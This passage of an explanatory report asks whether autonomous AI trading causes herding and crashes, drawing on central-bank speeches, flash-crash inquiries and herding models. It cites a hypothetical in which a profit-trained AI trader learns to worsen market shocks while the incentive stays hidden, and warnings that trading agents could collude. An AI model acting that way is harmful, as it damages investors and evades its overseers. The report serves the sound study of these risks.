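# Does autonomous AI decision-making in markets lead to herding, misinformation loops and runaway speculation?

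## What does the claim say, and how much do machines already decide?

Computers have placed orders on stock exchanges for decades. Most of this is algorithmic trading, in which a program decides the timing, price or size of an order, usually by fixed rules that a person wrote. In the last few years, financial firms have also begun to use AI agents, systems that choose and carry out actions towards a goal without anyone approving each step. Such an agent can read a company's accounts, assess its shares and place an order. Central bankers and many commentators worry that if large numbers of agents manage money, they might reach similar conclusions, act on false or recycled information, and drive prices into bubbles and crashes before anyone could step in.

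### How an order becomes a price

Most large exchanges keep an order book, a running list of offers to buy and to sell, each with a price and a quantity. If sellers of a share are offering 500 at £10.01, another 500 at £10.02 and 1,000 at £10.05, a fund that wants 1,200 shares at once will take the first two lots and 200 of the third. The latest trade sets the price that everyone sees, so this one order moves it from £10.01 to £10.05, though nothing about the company has changed. If half as many shares were on offer at each price and the next seller asked £10.20, the same order would use up all three lots and finish at £10.20.

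The two cases differ in liquidity, the ease of trading a large amount without moving the price much. Market makers supply much of it. These firms offer to buy and sell all day and profit from the gap between their two prices. They can withdraw their offers in a fraction of a second, and they have good reason to when prices swing, so liquidity can disappear when sellers most need it.

A price also has something to be right or wrong about. The fundamental value of an asset is what it is worth on the income that investors expect from it, discounted to today:

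V = D₁/(1+r) + D₂/(1+r)² + D₃/(1+r)³ + …

Here D₁ is the payment expected in the first year, and so on, and r is the yearly return that investors require. A share expected to pay £1 a year for ever is worth £10 if r is 10% and £12.50 if r is 8%, so a modest change of opinion about r can raise the value by a quarter. A bubble is a sustained rise of the price above fundamental value, driven by the expectation of selling at a higher price. People rarely agree that they are in a bubble while it lasts, partly because fundamental value depends so heavily on r.

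Trading can move a price towards an asset's value or away from it, depending on what traders look at. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the UK financial system, Jonathan Hall (2024) described two trading styles. Value traders look for economic information that the price has missed, and their trades correct it. Flow-analysis traders study who will have to buy or sell next. If they expect more selling of a share that is already cheap, they sell it too, which makes it cheaper. Hall acknowledged that real traders mix the two styles. But flow analysis can produce positive feedback, in which a price move causes trades that push the price further in the same direction. When this happens within minutes, the result may be a flash crash, a very fast, deep fall followed by a quick recovery.

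### Four claims in one

The worry about AI in markets bundles together four propositions, and each could be true without the others.

The first is that AI systems decide alike. Three things can produce this, and people often call all three herding. Ten funds might sell the same bank's shares on the same morning for any of these reasons. Herding is setting aside one's own information to follow what others do, as when a manager concludes from her own research that the bank is sound but sells because she sees the other funds selling. Groupthink is a group's convergence on one view because members suppress doubt or conform in discussion, as when two members of her investment committee have doubts but keep quiet in the meeting. Monoculture is reliance by many decision-makers on the same or similar models, so that their errors coincide without any copying, as when all ten funds give the bank's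 report to the same AI model and it misreads the same footnote each time. These problems need different remedies. For example, hiding each fund's trades from the others would reduce herding but not monoculture.

A misinformation loop is a cycle in which false or machine-made information moves decisions or prices, and people or machines then take the result as new evidence. For example, a program might publish a false story that a company has lost a contract. Trading agents sell, the price drops, and another program writes an article about the drop, which the next round of agents treats as confirmation. Testing this part of the claim requires finding out whether machines are misled by such material, whether they are misled more than people are, and how long the price stays wrong.

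A third, separate proposition is that similar decisions push prices away from fair value. But if every AI trader bought underpriced assets and sold overpriced ones, their similarity would bring prices to fair value faster. Similar decisions do harm only when combined with something else, such as a shared error, a strategy that follows the price, or a rush of orders that exceeds the available liquidity.

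The last proposition is that a lack of human oversight causes these problems. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve an action before it happens; with a human "on the loop", a person watches and can intervene. Mechanical controls can also substitute for human oversight. A circuit breaker halts or limits trading when prices move by a set amount, and a kill switch cancels a system's orders and stops it from trading. The proposition would hold if the same systems did damage without such checks and none with them. A crash in which machines took part does not by itself support the proposition, because markets crashed long before machines traded in them.

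### Three kinds of machine

The word "AI" covers programs that could go wrong in different ways. The simplest are rule-based algorithms. One common type splits a pension fund's order for a million shares into smaller orders and places them over a day. Another sells whenever a price falls below a set level. Anyone with the code can predict what one such program will do, but not what a thousand of them will do together.

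Reinforcement learning replaces the written rule with trial and error: the program acts, receives a reward (here, usually profit) and adjusts. Q-learning, a simple form, keeps a running estimate Q of how much each action is worth in each situation and corrects it after every step:

Q ← Q + α (reward + γ × best next Q − Q)

The term in brackets is the difference between what the program has just learned and what it had estimated. α sets how far that difference shifts the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. A program that profits from selling into a falling market will raise its estimate of that action's value and do it more often, even if no programmer intended this.

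A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, including forecasts, advice and trading orders. It becomes an LLM agent when it is connected to a trading account and to sources of news and prices. An LLM agent can use information that the other two kinds cannot easily handle, such as a chief executive's evasive answer to an analyst, but it can also be misled by false information it reads. People fear monoculture because only a few companies build the leading LLMs.

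Any of the three can have more or less freedom. At the lowest level, the system is a research assistant that summarises reports, and a person decides what to do about them. At the next level, it proposes trades that a person approves or rejects. At the third, it trades by itself within limits on size and loss while someone watches, and at the highest, it trades unattended. A system's freedom is separate from its sophistication, since a crude rule can run unattended for years while a bank may use its most capable LLM only to write summaries.

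### How far adoption has gone

People in this debate often say that machines do 60–70% of all share trading. Figures of this size date back to around 2009, when the research firm TABB Group estimated that high-frequency trading made up about 61% of US share volume, or 73% in one version of the estimate. High-frequency trading is the very fast kind of algorithmic trading, in which firms may hold a position for seconds or less. The US Securities and Exchange Commission wrote in 2010 that estimates varied widely but were typically 50% or higher. Later writers have applied the 60–70% range to algorithmic trading in general, and sometimes to AI. The range does not measure the use of AI, because the original estimates predate modern AI by several years and count rule-based programs. They also measure volume, so a firm that buys and sells the same share five hundred times a day adds heavily to the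 total even if it owns nothing by the evening. They don't measure the proportion of investment decisions that machines make, which is surely much smaller.

Trading algorithms were still fairly simple when Hall spoke in 2024. He cited a survey by the Dutch market regulator of firms that trade with their own money. Machine learning was common among them, but most of it was linear and logistic regression, which are standard statistical methods, applied to data such as recent price trends and the balance of orders in the order book. None of it used information about fundamentals. As Hall understood it, some firms used deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to search for trading signals, then put those signals into more traditional and predictable programs.

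The most useful evidence for 2026 is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, although Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions had changed. Among the 105 firms that gave more detailed answers, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people then made and executed. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Agents also seem to be rarely used for trading. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to do things like execute trades or initiate payments, even with planned uses included.

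Other surveys report much higher figures. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That would be well over half of all firms, compared with the Bank's 2%. The two surveys probably use different definitions of autonomy. An agent that files support tickets unasked has some autonomy, but not broad autonomy. The stricter measure is the better guide to autonomous decision-making in markets.

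It also fits what the Bank's own officials say. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave in June as deputy governor, Sarah Breeden (2026) said that firms were using autonomous AI in trading for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, and that this could change quickly. Computer Weekly reported the remark in *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The 60–70% and the "mostly research" are compatible because machines handle most orders, while people still make most of the decisions behind them, either directly or through rules they wrote.

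Using AI for research could still lead to herding. If fifty analysts ask the same model about the same company, their trades may coincide even though a person approves each one. As a rough indication of the scope for this, the three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 54% of the model-supply relationships that firms reported in the survey, according to Lewis Silkin.

In October 2025 the research company Nof1 began a small public trial in which six LLMs traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money each. They traded for about two and a half weeks without anyone approving their orders. All six received the same instructions and stream of market data, but no news. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four, from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, lost between about 30% and 63%.

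The ranking means little, since this was a single run with borrowed money in a volatile market. The spread is more interesting, because the LLMs got different results from identical inputs. But it is weak evidence against monoculture, because leverage turns small differences in timing into large differences in profit. The trial showed that LLMs can trade alone, though mostly badly. It did not show what a market full of them would do, since $60,000 is far too little to move the price of a major cryptocurrency.

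### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

Hall's 2024 speech is still among the most careful statements of the case. It is a thought experiment about two imaginary neural networks. One of them, "Val", is a value trader that takes in more data than any person can and adjusts faster, so capital flows to it and human rivals leave. Hall had seen this happen on a small scale. Early in his career, traders raced to react to US employment figures, and no sensible person now expects to beat machines at that. In the thought experiment, prices become more efficient, but once firms agree on the best design, nobody has a financial incentive to fund a different one, and the market loses the variety that had cushioned it. Hall's precedent was Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders. It nearly collapsed in 1998, when banks and funds were hiring mathematicians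 to chase the same supposedly free money.

"Flo", the flow-analysis trader, is the more disturbing of the two. It learns only from profit and may find that turmoil is profitable. It would then have an incentive to make a shock worse, and that incentive might stay hidden on ordinary days.

Hall said the risks lay in future systems and that he saw nothing of the sort in the market at the time. He described greater correlation as his "intuition" and said it was not guaranteed. AI models, he said, might even add variety at first and reduce it later. In October 2025 he told a committee of MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at present, the reporter Les Commons wrote in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

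By the time of his speech on 11 November 2026, near the end of his term, agents had become common in finance, though not in trading. According to Legal 500's summary, he spoke of a "new age of delegation" and worked through three case studies. He argued that AI agents bring an old risk in a new form, since anyone who hires a fund manager already runs the risk that the manager's aims differ from their own. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Instead of asking for new regulations, he emphasised governance, transparency and making agents obey the existing ones. Breeden had gone further in June, when she suggested that the existing rules might not be enough. The Financial Policy Committee as a whole took up the subject in its November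 assessment, and *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) says the committee was concerned about many agents at different institutions responding to similar information.

These warnings come from people whose job is to identify risks early. They are about what could happen, and none is based on a crash that AI agents caused.

The doubters start from the history of bubbles. The economist Robert Shiller, in *Irrational Exuberance* (2000), explained them largely by contagious enthusiasm. Rising prices produce stories of easy money, and the stories draw in more buyers, largely through envy. Laboratory experiments that Vernon Smith and colleagues published in 1988 fit this explanation. Their human subjects knew what income the asset would pay on average, but many of the markets still produced a bubble and a crash. On this view, a trader without envy or fear of missing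 out should calm a market. Economists at the Federal Reserve have found LLMs less prone than people to follow a crowd.

This is a serious objection to the idea that machines bring bubbles into a market that would otherwise be free of them. It is a much weaker objection to Hall's argument, in which Val fails because too many traders share one model and Flo does harm because harm is profitable. Neither outcome requires the machine to feel anything. LLMs also may not be free of this psychology, because they learned from text written by people, some of it during booms.

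## What did flash crashes show about automated trading?

AI agents have not yet caused a crash, but rule-based programs have taken part in several. Regulators and economists have examined the best-documented crashes trade by trade, and those records are the closest thing to a test of what happens when machines place most of the orders and something goes wrong.

### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

US stock markets opened that Thursday to bad news about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost about 2.5%. The crash itself started in Chicago, in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date. Investors use the E-mini to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall. One contract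 was then worth about $55,000.

Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, spent almost five months reconstructing the afternoon. According to their report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, buy orders in the E-mini's order book fell from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which officials later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to hedge shares it already owned. In its one sale of this size during the previous year, the company had combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May it used one program, which was set to sell at 9% of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price.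 The program finished in about 20 minutes.

Volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy, so an instruction that limits a seller to less than a tenth of the trading may still move the price a lot. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, such a program aims to sell 1,800 in the next. If volume rises to 60,000, it aims to sell 5,400, even if the extra trades are only fast firms passing the same contracts to one another.

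High-frequency firms bought many of the early batches and built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these at whatever price buyers offered. In the same minutes they bought and sold nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of all trading, and the price fell by about 3%. Then, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their net holding by only about 200. The joint report describes this as a "hot-potato" effect. The price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds, and the buy orders left in the book shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

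Arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences between closely related assets, spread the fall to the share market. They bought the cheap E-mini and sold either the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500. SPY lost over 6% in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders, but the exchange filled none of them until trading reopened with an auction. Some sellers held back, buyers returned and the price steadied. By 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the plunge.

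The mutual fund's program kept running throughout. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the remaining 40,000 or so in the six minutes after it, while the price was rising. The program's instruction had not changed, but a large, crude order was much less dangerous once buyers had returned.

### Why nobody bought Procter & Gamble

A separate crisis in individual shares began at about 2:45, just as the E-mini was starting to recover. Many firms that supply liquidity had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the situation. When the systems paused, staff had to decide whether to resume trading. Many offered to trade smaller amounts, widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, or left the market altogether. Some switched to manual trading and could follow only a few shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

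SEC staff interviewed these firms in the summer of 2010. Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who worked on the inquiry, summarized the interviews in a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*. Firms were hitting their limits on risk and losses, and they could not tell whether prices were really moving so fast or their data was wrong. They couldn't trade on wrong data, and they weren't sure they wanted to trade even if the data was right.

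Berman gave the example of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. Its shares were down 23% on the day at one point and 36% a minute later, as almost 500,000 shares traded. About $25 million of buying at the 23% discount would have absorbed all those shares, but nobody in the market provided it. The price rose by more than 25% in the next five minutes.

Other trades took place at absurd prices. Market makers at the time had to keep displaying offers to buy and sell, and those who wanted to leave the market met this obligation with offers at levels such as a penny or $100,000. When the reasonable offers ran out, ordinary investors' orders were matched with these. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Yet over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes were traded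 within 10% of their 2:40 prices. The main indices closed about 3% down.

Automated systems stopped trading first because people had programmed them to, and people then kept many of them switched off, so this was not a case of machines running out of control while people looked on. Firms also paused at different times, which Berman thought made things worse than if they had all paused together.

### Did fast traders cause the fall?

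The best evidence comes from *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, which uses a record of every E-mini trade and the account on each side, data that most researchers lack. They sorted over 15,000 accounts by behaviour. They classed accounts that bought and sold all day but never held much as intermediaries, and the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts made up 34% of all trading on the three days before the crash and 29% on 6 May, the day of the crash, when total volume had more than doubled.

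The researchers asked whether these accounts changed their behaviour when the price collapsed. They fitted an equation to the three normal days, second by second:

Δyₜ = α + φ Δyₜ₋₁ + δ yₜ₋₁ + Σ βᵢ Δpₜ₋ᵢ + error  (i = 0 to 20 seconds)

Here y is the number of contracts the group holds, Δy is the change in that number and Δp is the change in price. δ was negative, so the fast traders quickly got rid of whatever they held. The β coefficients for the current second and the few before it were positive, so these traders bought as the price rose and sold as it fell. During the crash, the coefficients for the slower intermediaries changed significantly, but almost none of those for the high-frequency accounts did while the price was falling.

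This result does not fully clear high-frequency traders of blame. On an ordinary day, they do little damage by selling as the price falls and never holding more than about 4,000 contracts between them, because somebody else soon wants to buy. Between 2:32 and 2:45 on 6 May, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, over seven times the most that high-frequency traders would hold. They bought up to their maximum and then started selling too, while the slower intermediaries kept what they had bought until after the trading pause.

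Fast traders also tended to trade just before prices moved. In the last 100 contracts traded before the highest bid dropped a step, they normally accounted for 55% of the aggressive selling, against 34% at other times. Once the bid had dropped, their share fell to 15%. They behaved much the same way on 6 May. Slower traders with standing orders therefore bought or sold at prices that were about to be out of date, which costs them money even on a quiet day.

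Kirilenko and colleagues softened their summary over the years. In a May 2011 draft, they concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by how they responded. By 2014, they wrote that these traders had contributed "by demanding immediacy". In the final version, they mostly describe the trading pattern and say they draw no causal conclusions from their equation. The analysis uses only completed trades, so it cannot show how many offers high-frequency traders withdrew before anyone accepted them.

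Still, high-frequency firms seem to have deepened the fall without starting it. Berman's data on the share market are consistent with this. In that market, 17 high-frequency firms made up 40–50% of trading by value, roughly their usual share. They took about as much liquidity as they supplied and became net sellers as prices declined.

The exchange, CME Group (2010), objected to the emphasis on the mutual fund, saying that the order was genuine hedging and that the exchange's own safeguards had worked. In a passage quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it added that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and under 9% of the volume while the program ran. Both figures are correct, but they compare the order with all trading, including contracts that were passed back and forth. The order was enormous compared with what the intermediaries were willing to hold, which was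 never more than 6,000 contracts in total. The exchange had a better point about the other sellers. Long-term investors sold over 80,000 contracts net before the pause and the program sold only 35,000, so most of the selling did not come from the mutual fund.

### The man in Hounslow

Five years later, US prosecutors named a different culprit, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. He had been spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead others about supply and demand. His software kept four to six very large sell orders in the book, at least three or four price steps above the best offer, and moved them whenever the price moved. Other traders could see the orders but were unlikely to trade against them.

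According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao's program ran for over four hours and 25 minutes on 6 May and modified its orders more than 81,000 times, while only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth $170–200 million and made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book. Sarao admitted that they had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. He had already spent four months in a London jail when a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in 2020. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes the lenient sentence to his help in identifying other cheats.

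The official 2010 report does not count against this theory. James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist at the time, said its investigators had the entire order book but did not look for spoofing, according to Treasury & Risk's *Trading abuses go unpunished* (2015).

In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) used order-book data accurate to the millisecond to test whether imbalances between buy and sell orders far from the current price predicted where the price went next. They found little or no relationship, and any effect was tiny. They judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash and thought the mutual fund's order, in an already unsettled market, was enough to explain it. But they could not rule out a chain reaction in which other programs read the false orders and scared off buyers.

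Two more facts weaken the case that Sarao was the main cause. He cancelled the orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest part of the fall. The CFTC (2015) also alleged that he had used the program on over 400 trading days, only one of which had a flash crash. He may well have made the market slightly more fragile than it already was, but his guilty plea is better evidence of what he did than of its effect on the market.

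Aldrich and colleagues also suggested that traders may have withdrawn because the public feed of SPY prices had fallen behind and the data looked wrong, though they called this idea preliminary. Berman's interviews give it limited support because most firms that supplied liquidity took their prices directly from the exchanges, not from the public feed.

### Four more crashes

Later episodes make it possible to see which features of 2010 were accidents.

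| Episode | Likely trigger | Depth | Speed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, 6 May 2010 | Large automated sale in a falling market | E-mini down over 5%, some shares down to a penny | Under 5 minutes | Most of the fall within about 25 minutes |
| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | None clear | 10-year yield moved by 0.16 percentage points | Minutes | Complete 12 minutes after the start |
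| US shares and funds, 24 August 2015 | Worldwide sell-off led by China | Over 20% of S&P 500 companies down 10% or more | First 15 minutes of trading | Most funds by mid-morning, but indices closed well down |
| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | None clear, selling at the quietest hour | About 9% against the dollar | Minutes at most | Most of it within about 10 minutes |
| Cryptocurrencies, 10 October 2025 | US tariff announcement | Bitcoin down about 14%, many smaller coins far more | Under an hour | Partial |

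The Treasury episode is the strangest, because it happened in the world's most liquid market for government debt and the price went up. The yield on the ten-year bond, which falls as the price rises, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and came back between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. The only notable news, slightly weak retail sales, was an hour old. After the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC examined the transactions, their *Joint Staff Report* (2015) identified no single cause and no giant order like the one in 2010.

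As in 2010, the order book thinned. Fast trading firms cut the size of their offers but kept their buying and selling prices close together. Banks widened the gap between theirs, and for a while they offered almost nothing for sale in part of the market. Both groups kept trading, and volume reached a record, so liquidity can shrink even when no one leaves the market. Prices can also recover without a trading halt, as they did that morning.

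August 2015 was different because there was real news. Chinese shares had fallen by over 8% that day and markets were dropping around the world. But some of the price moves still looked like a flash crash. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility* records that in the first 15 minutes over 40% of the companies in the NASDAQ-100, an index dominated by technology firms, hit lows at least 10% below their previous close. Some exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share, fell much further than their contents. SEC chair Mary Jo White said that trading had been paused in many of these funds, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. Regulators had introduced those pauses after 2010. With so many securities halted, arbitrageurs could not work out what a fund was worth or safely trade it against its contents, so they did not close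 the price gaps as they usually would.

Sterling fell just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, when few dealers anywhere were working. The Markets Committee of the Bank for International Settlements, a body of central bankers, published its inquiry in 2017 as *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016*. It blamed a combination of factors, including the hour, automatic selling to hedge options, and junior staff with tight risk limits. The committee also thought the Chicago exchange had done harm by halting sterling futures, because banks whose pricing programs relied on the futures price then withdrew from the main currency market too.

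### Automatic liquidation in crypto

Most cryptocurrency exchanges let traders borrow heavily. A trader who puts up $1,000 to control $10,000 of Bitcoin has nothing left after a 10% fall, so the exchange's software automatically sells the position shortly before that point. The sale pushes the price down and triggers the next trader's forced sale. The exchange's rules therefore create positive feedback, and like the program of 2010, the software sells regardless of whether the price is sensible.

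On Friday 10 October 2025, shortly before 5 p.m. in New York, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Stock exchanges had closed for the weekend, but crypto exchanges trade around the clock, and few have anything like the market-wide halts that share markets use. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to below $105,000, and some smaller coins briefly lost most of their value. CoinGlass, a data firm, counted over $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. The total may be higher, because some exchanges do not report every liquidation.

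On Binance, the largest crypto exchange, a token called USDe that is meant to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents for a few minutes, though it stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Traders had pledged USDe as security for their loans, and Binance's software valued it at the price on its own exchange, so it liquidated traders' positions when that price fell. Binance later paid around $283 million in compensation.

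Bitcoin regained perhaps half of its loss within a day, but by November it was below $90,000. Part of the October fall was a reasonable response to news about trade, and other things happened in the following weeks, so there is little basis for blaming the liquidations for the later price. But the episode weakens the idea that crashes in automated trading always reverse within the day. Borrowers whose positions the software had already liquidated could not benefit from the rebound.

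### What the same machines do on ordinary days

A record of only crashes would be a biased sample. The standard study of normal conditions is *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011). It uses a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange that increased algorithmic trading in some shares before others, for reasons unrelated to the shares themselves. The exchange replaced clerks who updated the displayed prices by hand with software that did so instantly, which helped algorithms much more than people. It introduced the software to one group of shares at a time.

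For large companies, more algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, so investors paid less to trade. New information also reached prices more through changes in quotes and less through trades at outdated prices. The study found no clear effect for small companies. The economists noted that share prices were mostly rising during the period they studied and that algorithms might be less helpful in turbulent markets.

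Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan tested part of this in 2014 with data on 26 high-frequency firms from 2008 and 2009, both turbulent years. Overall, the firms traded in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors, even on the most volatile days. This is some of the best evidence that high-frequency trading can steady a market.

A later study by Brogaard and colleagues, *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), may explain how both this finding and the flash crashes can be true. The researchers looked at the most extreme ten-second price moves in individual shares. When one share moved sharply alone, high-frequency traders usually traded against the move and softened it. When several shares moved at once, the traders took more liquidity than they supplied. A firm can cover a loss on one share with profits from hundreds of others, but not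 when they all fall together. The researchers found little evidence that high-frequency traders caused the extreme moves.

The staff who studied the Treasury market asked whether automated trading might improve liquidity on average at the risk of rare, severe failures. The studies are consistent with that trade-off but do not establish it. Nobody knows how often a market of human dealers would have failed under the same pressure, and the money that better liquidity saves on ordinary days matters to anyone with a pension.

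### How far does this carry over to AI?

Most of the programs in these episodes probably followed fixed rules. Outsiders have never seen the code, but fixed rules were normal at the time, and the two best-understood cases, the mutual fund's order and crypto liquidation, used very simple ones. The lesson of 2010 is partly that people gave a machine a bad instruction. A program that learned from experience might discover that selling into an empty order book is expensive and slow down. It might also discover, like Hall's "Flo", that selling ahead of a slower seller is profitable. We can't tell from the flash crashes which it would learn, because no program in them is known to have learned anything of the kind.

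Flash crashes are more informative about what happens when traders act alike. In 2010, intermediaries could absorb a few thousand contracts, but long-term sellers sold 30,000 more than long-term buyers bought. Stability depends on the size of the orders that arrive on one side at the same time, relative to what intermediaries will hold. LLM agents could create a similar imbalance without trading fast. If fifty funds gave the same bad news to the same model, and each sold 1,500 contracts in the next 15 minutes, they would sell 75,000 in total, as many as the order that helped cause the 2010 crash.

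AI agents could just as plausibly make a flash crash less severe. Procter & Gamble fell 36% in 2010 because nobody could decide within a minute or two that the company was still worth roughly what it had been worth at lunchtime. Human analysts are too slow to make that judgment, and high-frequency programs don't make it. An AI agent could, and if a few had been watching with permission to buy, the price might have stopped falling much sooner. But firms stopped trading that day because they no longer trusted their data, and a sensible firm would probably withdraw its AI agent's permission to buy for the same reason.

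Flash crashes are good evidence that automated markets can run out of buyers very suddenly, but very weak evidence that machines would push prices too high in the first place. Prices recovered quickly on 6 May because nothing had happened to the companies, and enough investors knew it once they had time to look. A bubble lasts for months or years because the investors who ought to correct the price are the ones pushing it up, and a five-second pause in trading would not stop them. Recovery can also be slow after a crash involving trading programs, as in October 1987, when computerised selling contributed to the fall and US shares took almost two years to regain their peak.

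## Do AI investors copy one another?

Many traders might sell at once because they are copying each other, and the market can then run out of buyers. Two 1992 papers, one by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch and the other by Abhijit Banerjee, showed how people who reason well can end up following a crowd that knows almost nothing.

### How a herd forms

Suppose people decide one after another whether to buy a share at a fixed price. The share is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private hint, or signal, that is right 70% of the time. Everyone can see earlier people's decisions but not their signals.

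The first person follows her signal. The second does the same if his signal agrees with her choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, so he tosses a coin. Suppose both of them bought and the third person's signal is bad. She knows that the first buyer had a good signal and that the second probably did, though he may have bought on a coin toss. Together these narrowly outweigh her own signal. She should think there is a 57% chance that the share is good, so she buys. The fourth person can work out that she would have bought with either signal, so he learns nothing from her purchase. That puts him in the same position she was in, and he buys too. So does everyone after him, in what is called an information cascade.

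If p is the chance that a signal is right, the first two people both choose wrongly with probability (1−p)(2−p)/2. They choose differently with probability p(1−p), in which case their choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh. The chance that a cascade eventually settles on the wrong choice is therefore

(1−p)(2−p) / 2(1−p+p²)

For p = 0.7 this is 0.39/1.58, or about 25%.

A cascade is right 75% of the time, even if ten thousand people join it. Someone who ignored everyone else would be right 70% of the time, so copying helps each person slightly. But the group would do better by pooling its signals. If 11 people did so and went with the majority, they would be right about 92% of the time. A small piece of public news can also reverse a cascade, because everyone in it knows how little evidence started it.

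Banerjee's example was a choice between two restaurants. People slightly favour restaurant A in advance, but 99 out of 100 have private information that B is better. If the one person whose information favours A chooses first and goes there, the second person's information cancels his, so she follows the general preference for A, and all 100 can end up eating there.

### What a moving price changes

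Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky pointed out in 1998 that simple cascades, in which people ignore their own information and copy those before them, don't occur when prices adjust after each trade. Suppose an asset will turn out to be worth either 100 or 0, its price starts at 50, and each trader has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The first trader buys. A market maker infers that she had a good signal and raises the price to 70. If the second trader has a bad signal, the two signals cancel and he values the asset at 50, so he sells. If he has a good one, he values it at about 84 and buys. Either way, he acts on his own signal, and his trade reveals it to the market maker, who can then set a more accurate price.

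Herding returns when traders know something the market maker doesn't. In one version of the model, there is only a 15% chance that anything has happened to the asset, but if something has, 95% of traders receive a signal about it. A trader who receives a signal therefore knows there is news, while the market maker has to treat most orders as noise and adjusts the price slowly. After two purchases, the price is only about 58. A trader with a negative signal who believes the earlier buyers followed their own signals will value the asset at about 69, so she buys despite her own signal.

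This kind of herding usually ends itself, because the price keeps rising until traders act on bad signals again. Avery and Zemsky found serious mispricing only when they added uncertainty about how well informed the other traders were. Traders can then mistake copying for informed buying. That condition seems easy to meet if nobody can tell whether ten buyers are ten analysts or ten copies of one LLM.

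The trader who buys at 58 is herding, but she makes money on average, and the prices she trades at may even become accurate sooner. Depositors who follow others out of a bank that really is insolvent also benefit from herding. Other herding loses money for those who do it, as when small investors bought shares in the video-game retailer GameStop in 2021 because others were buying them. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued in 1990 that a fund manager may follow the crowd because being wrong along with others does less harm to a career than being wrong alone, so herding can help the manager while losing the client money.

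Better reasoning should reduce mistaken herding among AI investors. But it might well increase profitable herding, which can still lead everyone in the wrong direction when the early signals were wrong.

### The Federal Reserve experiment

In a study published in 2009, Cipriani and Guarino tested this model on 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London. The participants traded in groups of eight. Before each trade, everyone stated what they would do with a good signal and what they would do with a bad one, so the researchers could see whether the signal changed their decision. A computer then chose one person to trade and drew that person's signal. Participants kept their profits, which were converted to pounds.

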